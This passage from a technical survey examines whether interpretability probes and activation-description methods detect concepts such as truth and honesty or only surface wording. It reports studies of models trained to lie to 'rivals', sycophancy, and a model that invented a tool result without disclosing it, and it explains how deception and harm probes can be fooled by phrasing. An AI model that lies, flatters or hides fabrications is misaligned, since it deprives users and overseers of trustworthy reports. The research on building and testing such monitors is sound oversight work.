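Calling a premise incorrect weakened its effect but didn't reverse it. This may be reasonable for the science questions, because their premises are mostly true facts and a model might rely on its own knowledge over the text. That can't explain the picture results, because the model has no information about the picture except the text. When the text says that "children playing in water" is an incorrect description of a picture, the probe's confidence that the children are wet still increases. A detector that responded to "children" and "water" and largely ignored "incorrect" would do the same. The probe had never seen a rejected premise in training, which may be part of the reason, but a probe trained without premises did even worse. Its average rose to 0.67 after a supporting premise that the text called correct and to 0.75 after one it called incorrect.

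Irrelevant text also shifted the probes' scores. For the science probe in the table, replacing the premise with random characters shifted the score about half as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise shifted it slightly more. For a similar probe trained without premises, random characters shifted the score as much as the real premise did.

In a causal test on Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues moved a premise's activation away from "true" along the probe's direction. Hypotheses that the premise supported then scored up to about ten percentage points lower, while those it contradicted scored higher. The model therefore seems to use something along this direction when it draws conclusions, which partly meets the condition of use. Schouten and colleagues still conclude that current truth probes don't justify attributing beliefs to models, because the scores aren't coherent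 enough. The incoherence could come from the probes or from the models, whose answers can also be affected by irrelevant text.

### Letting a model describe the activation

Another approach is to have a language model describe the activation in sentences. A sentence can contain "not", "if" and "Maria said", so it can express everything the list about Maria and Tom leaves out. But a language model will produce a fluent sentence whether or not the activation supports it.

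Patchscopes, a method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, needs no extra training. The researcher takes an activation from one prompt and inserts it into a second prompt in place of a placeholder. The second prompt might ask the model to describe the placeholder or complete a sentence about it. The model then continues as usual, and its answer can be a phrase or a sentence. The researcher can ask different questions about the same activation.

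However, the model's answer to the second prompt may come from a common association rather than from the inserted activation. Suppose the first text is about a blue banana, and the researcher inserts the activation into "The colour of … is". The model might answer "yellow" because bananas usually are, even if the activation contains "blue". If the first text is about an ordinary banana, "yellow" is uninformative too, since the model could have got it from the word "banana" alone. Unusual facts are therefore a better test of the method than common ones.

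Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, are trained for the task. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. After some initial practice on text summaries, the researchers train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible:

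error = average of ‖h − reconstruction(description of h)‖²

The pair explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the initial practice and 60 to 80 per cent after full training.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. A readout of "Russian" could have meant that the topic was Russian or that the model was about to switch languages. Descriptions written in full sentences suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

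Editing the descriptions can also change what the model writes. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet that rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words. They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation. The couplet then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

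### Invented details

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions tend to get the theme right but particulars wrong. If a text mentions a dynasty, for example, the verbalizer may name a king who doesn't appear in the text. Claims that recur at neighbouring positions are more likely to be true, so the researchers looked for repeated themes in the descriptions.

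A sentence has an advantage over a list of words because it gives particulars, such as who did what, but the verbalizer is prone to inventing these. If only the theme is reliable, the sentence may give little more dependable information than a good list.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) examined the problem using Qwen3-8B. One text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The verbalizer correctly described an event promoting Korean, but placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions became vague, such as "academic event or presentation announcement". Applying the penalty briefly at the end of training made claims more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness. But it also made the verbalizer less likely to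 report a concept that the researchers had added to the activations. This may be because the training rewards claims that match the text, and an added concept isn't in the text.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a good description either. The verbalizer could repeat the text that produced the activation, which would help the reconstructor without showing a reader how the model interpreted that text. One variant that received activations from twelve positions copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text accounted for 64 per cent of the variance, while the variant reached about 80 per cent.

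Longer training made some descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improved. The verbalizer became worse at mentioning a plausible method behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem and at indicating when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information helps little in reconstructing the activation, so training gradually replaces it with information that helps more.

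Still, the descriptions can reveal things that the model's output doesn't state. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's age group, native language or historical period from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. In another test, the model had to use a broken lookup tool and made up a result without disclosing it. Some descriptions of the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records", and a judge flagged only about 1 per cent of descriptions from honest transcripts.

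Explaining why the model gave an answer was harder. Bazzani and Mossing added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions by marking a wrong option, and checked whether the model made the same mistake without the hint. They tested whether the descriptions distinguished mistakes caused by the hint from other mistakes. Performance on this test stopped improving after 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method raised it. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

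## Which tests can tell a word detector from a concept detector?

A detector that responds to a concept's usual wording can score almost perfectly if the concept and that wording occur together in the test data. Researchers can check for this in several ways. Each check rules out some explanations of a good score but not others, so it matters which checks a detector has passed.

### Random labels for words

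The standard check on probes is the control task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 categories. They then assigned each distinct word one of the 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label wherever it appeared. For example, "cat" might always be labelled "past-tense verb". Because the random labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its label.

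selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the grammar task. But the 1,000-unit probe learned random labels almost as well as it learned grammar, so much of its 97.3 per cent score could come from remembering, for example, that "cat" is usually a noun. Cutting it to 10 units barely lowered its grammar score but lowered its random-label score by 12 points.

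The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because the word itself is easier to recover there.

A probe with low selectivity could have memorised words, but low selectivity doesn't show that it did. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74 per cent on random labels, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. An activation that identifies a word also determines any label fixed to that word, so a high score on random labels needn't be a fault of the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how much information it takes to convey the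 labels to someone who has the activations, which doesn't require tuning the probe's size.

High selectivity can also mislead. Barez and colleagues take it to show that the representation encodes the property, but this is too strong when the label belongs to a whole text. Suppose all the honest transcripts in a collection are customer-service logs and all the dishonest ones are role-plays. A probe that detects the log format will do well on the real labels and badly on random labels for words, so it will look selective even if it has learned nothing about honesty.

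Researchers can adapt the control to a confound they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which kept position as informative as before but removed the predictive value of everything else. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't fully explain the probes' performance, but this control doesn't rule out confounds the researchers didn't consider.

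Shuffling all the labels at once is a much weaker check. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it to confirm that a result doesn't come from the balance of labels or the fitting procedure. The paper adds other controls because a probe that follows any real confound would pass the shuffle test.

### Can the text alone do as well?

Another check is to train a classifier on the text without access to the model. The simplest kind is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but not their order.

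*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of classifier on requests to an AI assistant. The task was to decide whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs any processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. The probes read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A second test set had misleading wording. For example, one query said that a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asked how many it lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is in the question.

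The scores below count a query as correct only if all three decisions are right.

| Classifier | 920 ordinary queries | 220 misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embedding from another model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

Word counts alone classify 83 per cent of ordinary queries correctly, so most of the probe's 94 per cent accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond which words appear. The 11-point gap shows that the probe has some information that word counts lack, which could be the concept, word order or style.

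The 22-point gap on misleading queries is better evidence, because the obvious cue in those queries points to the wrong answer. But the probe's own score fell by 34 points, so either wording affects it a good deal or these queries are harder in other ways. The queries also misled the bag-of-words classifier less than one might expect. It was right 62 per cent of the time on the decision each query was meant to confuse, while a classifier that always followed the misleading cue would have scored close to zero.

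How much a probe adds to a text-only classifier depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 for toxicity, against 0.95 for a method based on activations from a small Qwen model. For sentiment the figures were 0.83 and 0.97, because word counts are a poor guide to sarcasm and phrases such as "not bad". Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, was easy to detect from wording. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text-only classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probe's AUROC for Gemma-3-12B and 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.

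Even when the text classifier matches the probe, the probe may be reading more than words, because the two could reach the same answers in different ways. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that word counts separated harmful requests from harmless ones with 84 to 100 per cent accuracy, while probes scored over 98 per cent. The datasets were therefore too easy to reveal what the probes had learned. To find that out, the researchers needed texts in which the wording did not predict the harm.

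### Crossing the word with the concept

A crossed design includes every combination of the word and the concept. Suppose a car dealer says "Honestly, this car has never been in an accident", and the rest of the text makes clear whether that is true. The same dealer can also leave out "Honestly". Here are invented average scores for an honesty detector on many texts of this kind:

| | Speaker is honest | Speaker is lying |
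|---|---|---|
| Word present | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Word absent | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To get the effect of the word, compare the rows and average over the columns. For the effect of honesty, do the reverse:

word effect = ½ [(0.9 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.1)] = 0.7

honesty effect = ½ [(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.2 − 0.1)] = 0.1

So this is mainly a word detector. But if a dataset contains only honest speakers who use the word and liars who don't, the detector shows a gap of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 between honest and dishonest texts and looks like an excellent honesty detector. A real honesty detector, which would give 0.2 to a liar who uses the word and 0.8 to an honest speaker who doesn't, would show the same gap on this dataset. More data of the same two kinds wouldn't distinguish the detectors, because they differ only on the kinds of text that are missing.

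The averages can also hide a detector's dependence on the word. If the four scores were 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, in the same order, the honesty effect would be 0.3. All of it would come from texts that contain the word, and the detector could not detect honesty in texts without it.

Wang and colleagues' experiments fill three of the four cells for harmful requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Then they had it reword the harmless versions. These are the results for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with requests from a collection called AdvBench:

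| Request | Flagged as harmful |
|---|---|
| Harmful, original phrasing | 99.5% |
| Harmless, same phrasing | 79.4% |
| Harmless, reworded | 4.0% |

Making the content harmless lowered the share of flagged requests by 20 percentage points, and rewording lowered it by another 75, so phrasing clearly mattered more here. The probes also responded to individual words, flagging 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

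The missing test case is harmful content in ordinary phrasing. The closest evidence comes from probes that Wang and colleagues trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on others. A probe on the same Llama model detected only 42 per cent of the AdvBench requests and 29 per cent of those in another collection. But the collections differ in more than phrasing, so phrasing alone may not explain these low rates.

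Some combinations of word and concept are rare in ordinary text, so researchers have to construct them. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misaligned models, tested existing deception probes on text that looks deceptive but isn't, including sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, and translations of somebody else's lie. The probes often raised false alarms. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) adapts the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The model should answer "forest", but the familiar meaning favours "hospital". A matching prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has little meaning of its own and changes nothing else, which isolates the effect of the familiar word. Researchers can also randomise which symbol stands for "true",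 or insert suspected trigger words into unrelated text.

A missing combination of two properties is easy to overlook when neither property is a visible word. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, describes training data in which the true answer and the answer the model was supposed to give were always the same. With such data, the labels can't be used to tell which of the two a probe has learned.

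Even a complete crossed design separates only the properties it crosses. If the honest dealers speak in longer sentences than the dishonest ones in both rows of the table, the honesty effect of 0.1 could come from sentence length.

### Rewording the text

Paraphrase tests are easier to run. They change the wording and keep the meaning, so a concept detector's score should stay about the same.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Probes distinguished the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the AUROC fell almost to chance, even though the same kind of probe had transferred well to a different set of exam questions in four of the five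 models. It isn't clear why rewording the questions hurt the probes more than switching to different ones, but the result shows that testing a probe on a new dataset can't replace testing it on paraphrases.

Some paraphrases change too little to tell a word detector from a concept detector. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a detector of correct answers by adding phrases such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put," to the start of each answer. The detector still reached an AUROC of 0.926 on questions it hadn't seen. This rules out a detector that depends on how an answer begins. But the answer's own words stayed the same, so a detector that had learned which words tend to occur in correct answers would also have passed.

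A word detector can still pass a more thorough paraphrase test if it covers synonyms. One that responds to "honest", "truthful" and "candid" will still respond to most rewordings of a sentence about honesty, but it would miss the earlier sentence about Maria and the double bill, which contains none of these words. Translation is a stricter test of the same kind. Some confounds don't depend on wording. Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning left a strong trace in the activations regardless of the content of the training data, and a probe that detected such a trace could pass any paraphrase test.

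A probe's failure on reworded text is also ambiguous. Rewording may push the activations outside the range of the probe's training data, so the probe may fail even though the model still represents the concept.

### Removing what the probe reads

A detector could pass all of these tests by reading information that the model never uses. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting it from the activations and checking whether the model still predicted words as well. They studied BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words.

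1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the directions the probe relies on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Have the model predict words from the altered activations, and compare the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

In the version below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94 per cent.

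| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe was fairly good at detecting where a phrase starts, but BERT predicted words just as accurately without that information. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt BERT's word predictions, though six is a small sample.

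BERT may still use phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues deleted this information at the very end of the model, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. When they hid the target word and deleted phrase boundaries from the middle layers instead, accuracy fell a little.

Large drops in accuracy are also hard to interpret, because the procedure can delete too much. To remove grammatical relations, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from activations with 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties, and for two of them random deletions did more damage than the targeted ones. They then tried two more precise methods. One of these, mean projection, deletes one direction per class. Using it to remove the 12 parts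 of speech lowered word prediction accuracy from 94 to 87 per cent, while random deletions had almost no effect. So BERT probably does use parts of speech, but the original drop of 32 points exaggerated how much.

Greater precision doesn't help if the probe has learned a confound. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can rely partly on correlated features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Suppose gender and profession are correlated in the data. The probe's direction for gender then partly encodes profession, so deleting it also removes information about profession. The model gets worse at naming professions, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it was using gender. Mean projection has the same weakness, because the difference between two class averages includes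 everything that varies with the class.

Elazar and colleagues tried to guard against this by giving the model back the correct labels for the deleted property, which restored its accuracy in most cases. But they had to retrain the later layers to use these labels, and they acknowledge that the retraining could have made up for other losses.

Researchers often delete only the direction that a probe found, which usually removes too little. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), an activation holds the same fact *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*). If the model reads the second copy, its behaviour doesn't change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model doesn't need *y*. If the model reads the first copy, its performance collapses, even though a new probe could still find *y* in the second.

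Jiang studied small models trained to keep track of a changing state, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. On two such tasks, deleting one direction reduced accuracy by at most 5 per cent. Repeating the deletion, as in amnesic probing, reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten cases, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 4 per cent. Similarly, when removing the token direction for "France" had little effect on Claude's ability to name the country, the model may still have represented the idea of France in some other form.

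No intervention strength avoids both deleting too little and deleting too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found that stronger interventions generally remove more of the target but also do more damage to everything else. An intervention can also change the output for the wrong reason. In work by Makelov and colleagues, cited by Jiang, altering part of an activation changed the answer through a normally inactive pathway.

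Even a clean causal effect can't settle whether a direction stands for a word or a concept unless it reaches beyond the word itself, as it did when "ant" replaced "spider". *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) describes a test that traces which of the model's internal features feed a concept probe and which feed the next token, then disables the features that feed only one of them. If the concept and the word are separate, disabling the probe-only features should lower the probe's score without changing the next token, and disabling the token-only features should change the token without affecting the score. If the probe merely follows the upcoming word, its score should change along with the token when the token-only features are disabled.

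## Do truth probes read the truth of a statement or an answer word?

The simplest way to read truth from an activation *h* is to subtract the score of "False" from the score of "True":

token score = (row for "True" − row for "False") · h

The rows come from the unembedding matrix. A trained truth probe has the same form, but its direction comes from examples. In the plainest version, researchers subtract the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones:

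probe score = (average for true statements − average for false statements) · h

The two scores should agree when a model is about to answer a true-or-false question honestly, because its activation must then favour "True" for statements it classifies as true. They need not agree while the model is only reading a statement. If the probe tracks truth, they should disagree when the model is about to lie.

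### Reading a statement and answering a question

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for where LLaMA-2-13B stores the truth of a statement. They gave the model two statements about cities, one labelled TRUE and one labelled FALSE, and had it label a third, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced one activation at a time with the matching one from a prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the model shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

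Activations in three places made a difference. Those at the city's name probably identified the city. Those at the end of the prompt, where the model answers, decoded to "true", "True" and "TRUE" under the unembedding matrix, so a token score works there. The third group was over the statement's last word and full stop.

Marks and Tegmark took their truth directions from the model's activations at the full stop after each statement. They removed the labelled examples and the request for a label from the prompt, so the model was not being prompted to produce an answer word. True and false statements still separated along a line, which is good evidence that a model can represent something close to truth without being about to write "True".

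Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer one reason why a model would encode truth. If true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, a model can predict later text better by tracking whether the text so far is true. A one-layer transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction. A direction learned this way needn't be tied to an answer word, though it might represent the reliability of the surrounding text as much as the truth of any one sentence.

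*Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories* (Lee and Yoshinaga, March 2026) directly compares token scores with a trained probe at the position where the model answers. Lee and Yoshinaga told six models to reply with exactly "True" or "False" to 6,084 statements. They used the logit lens to track the scores of "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect" through the layers, averaging each word's score over its spellings. A small neural network predicted from these scores whether the statement was true, and another of the same design predicted it from the full activation at the layer where it did best. Both were tested on subjects they hadn't seen in training.

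| Model | Model's own answers | Full activation | Scores of six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |

The scores of the six answer words at each layer predicted truth almost as well as probes that used thousands of numbers per layer. However, the prompt required one of those six words as the answer, so this is the setting where token scores and truth probes should agree. The smallest model's answers were no better than guessing, but its token scores still carried information about truth. This can happen if the model nearly always gives the same answer. Its score for "True" could be higher for true statements than for false ones, but not by enough to change the word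 it writes.

Lee and Yoshinaga also found that "True" and its synonyms rose in the ranking at earlier layers than the negative words, whichever answer the model finally gave. A "True" near the top of an early readout is therefore weak evidence that the statement is true.

### Probes without labels

Some early truth probes used no labels at all. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which takes pairs of statements that can't both be true and looks for a direction that treats them consistently. If *p* is the probe's output for a statement and *q* its output for the opposite statement, training minimises

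(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The left term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The right term is there to stop the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. The method often worked well with few pairs, which the paper cites as a sign that the direction is easy to find.

But other properties can also hold for exactly one statement in each pair. If every pair comes from a text in which a character called Alice agrees with exactly one of the two statements, a probe for her opinion would satisfy the formula perfectly. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes this objection in general form and supports it with experiments in which contrast-consistent search and similar methods found other prominent features instead of knowledge. Labels help only if the labelled data separate truth from the properties that usually occur with it.

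### What "not" does to a truth probe

Association is one property that can accompany truth. Paris and France are associated, so a detector for associated pairs would label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. A detector for probable text would have a similar problem, because "France" is also the most likely country after "Paris is not in". In Marks and Tegmark's data, the correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for plain city statements and −0.63 for negated ones.

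Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), described the problem with two directions. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *n* be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, roughly,

h = t·g + t·n·a + everything else

Here *g* is a general truth direction and *a* is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. The product *t·n* is +1 for both sentences about Paris and France, so in these examples *a* tracks whether the two names are associated.

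In plain statements *n* is always +1, so a probe trained only on them finds the sum *g + a*. Among negated statements, the difference between true and false lies along *g − a*. The gap that the probe shows there is proportional to

(g + a) · (g − a) = |g|² − |a|²

If *a* is longer than *g*, the gap is negative and the probe ranks false statements above true ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain city statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, although by layer 8 they were almost perfect on plain statements. At layer 7, *a* accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and *g* for 9 per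 cent. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied. In the middle layers, *g* accounted for more than *a*, and probes trained the same way worked well on negated statements.

So the model seems to represent association before it represents truth, and which of the two a probe detects can depend on its layer. Model size also matters. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false "larger than" statements separated in the opposite direction from true and false "smaller than" statements in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but both kinds separated in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter version.

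Asking a question also changes the direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on prompts that asked whether the statement was correct and ended in "Answer:". The two sets of probes had very different directions, and in arithmetic the bare-statement probes lost much of their accuracy on the question prompts. Probes trained on differently worded questions had similar directions, even though one question called for "TRUE" or "FALSE" and another for "yes" or "no". This counts against the idea that the question probes detect one particular upcoming word, but they could still detect that the model is about to answer in the affirmative.

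Truth directions also became weak when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Probes were nearly perfect on statements about how many of two listed cities are in Germany. With five cities, the AUROC dropped to about 0.75, and most of that drop occurred between two and three cities. Much of the evidence for truth directions comes from facts that a model can simply recall.

### One truth direction or many?

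In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have truth directions at every level of generality. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

These probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model gave up its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements and the researchers counted *true* ones as lies. A probe trained on all the kinds of lying together did well on every kind, including these two.

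Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single kind fails to find it. But the labels in the "dishonest person" data are reversed, so a direction that succeeds there must depend on what the prompt led the user to expect, not only on whether the statement is true. That makes it closer to honesty in context. It could also be a sum of several narrower directions, a possibility Ying and colleagues raise.

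Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' directions was a poor guide to whether one would work on the other's data. A better measure gives more weight to directions in which the test activations actually vary:

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

where *u* and *v* are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary measure. Two truth directions can therefore look almost unrelated and still rank the same statements in nearly the same order.

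Some of the separation comes from the training that turns a base model into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the statement types detected agreement with the user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model and 0.62 in the chat version.

Ying and colleagues found narrow directions by removing the general ones from the activations and training new probes on what was left. Adding the narrow directions to Llama 3.1 8B while it answered factual questions mostly strengthened its preference for the right answer slightly, while adding the general direction slightly weakened it. These results fit the earlier finding about antonyms, in which the most abstract representation didn't have the most influence on the output.

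Subtracting "False" from "True" also assumes that the two are opposites. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this on 16 models by adding a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false. When they trained separate probes for true, false and neither, the directions for true and false weren't opposite. The probe for the third class may partly detect unfamiliar names, since all its examples contained made-up words. Still, a difference near zero between the token scores is ambiguous, because "True" and "False" could both be strong or both be absent, so it helps to look at the two scores separately.

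### The ally and the rival

The hardest case for a truth probe is a model that has learned to lie. Researchers usually have plenty of examples of honest answers, so they train the probe on those. If the probe then scores below 0.5 on lies, they may conclude that the model hides the truth or no longer represents it. Jayabahu shows that the training labels alone can cause such a low score.

In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the value of a secret flag, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the prompt says which letter stands for which value. Both the letters and their meanings change from trial to trial. Here is one pair of trials, with L standing for 0 and K for 1:

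| | Asked by an ally | Asked by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter for that answer | K | L |

On ally trials, the true value always matches the prescribed answer, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained on those trials are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite. The probe's AUROC for truth is the chance that a random trial with true value 1 scores above a random trial with true value 0. Relabelling the trials by prescribed answer swaps the two groups, so

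AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

with ties counted as half. This is arithmetic and holds for any model. A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is the same thing as a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994.

That figure comes from Gemma-2-9B, which Jayabahu trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. Over three training runs, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth at the final layer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the true value as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still encoded the true value there.

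The changing letters rule out a simple explanation of the 0.006. The letter that the model is about to write has almost no correlation with the prescribed answer, so the probe can't be following a fixed output token. In a version of the game where the model answered with the digit itself, deleting the direction that distinguishes the two answer tokens and retraining the probe made almost no difference either. A probe can thus fail to read truth without reading an answer *word*. It may follow the answer in a more abstract form, as "the answer to give is 0". (The model never made a mistake with rivals, so the experiment can't distinguish the answer it was supposed to give from the one it gave.)

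No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can give the true value, which equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. The probe trained on both kinds of trial therefore can't be just a combination of those two variables.

Perfect aliasing can produce a reversed readout, but it doesn't always. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the true value, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In the Gemma model, the ally-trained probe read the true value correctly at earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, as expected if the later layers prepare the answer.

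A probe that scores perfectly on honest data can still fail on deceptive data. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B several differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, and tested two probes on one of the wordings. One probe was trained on that wording's ally trials, and the other was carried over from a different wording. Both were perfect on the ally trials, but on the rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

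Training on both roles used about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal amounts of data. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 0.006 to 1.000 comes from separating the labels. This training also requires labelled lies, which someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may not have.

The most serious limit is that the prompt states the flag's value, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has concluded. Jayabahu therefore also tried prompts that made the model work out the value by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against mere copying. But no model in this version of the experiment reliably both told allies the truth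 and deceived rivals, so the main result remains untested for inferred facts. When Jayabahu applied directions learned on stated values to inferred ones in another Gemma model, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282.

The experiments also did not show that the model uses the direction. Adding it to the lying Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

### Conspiracy theorists and brackets

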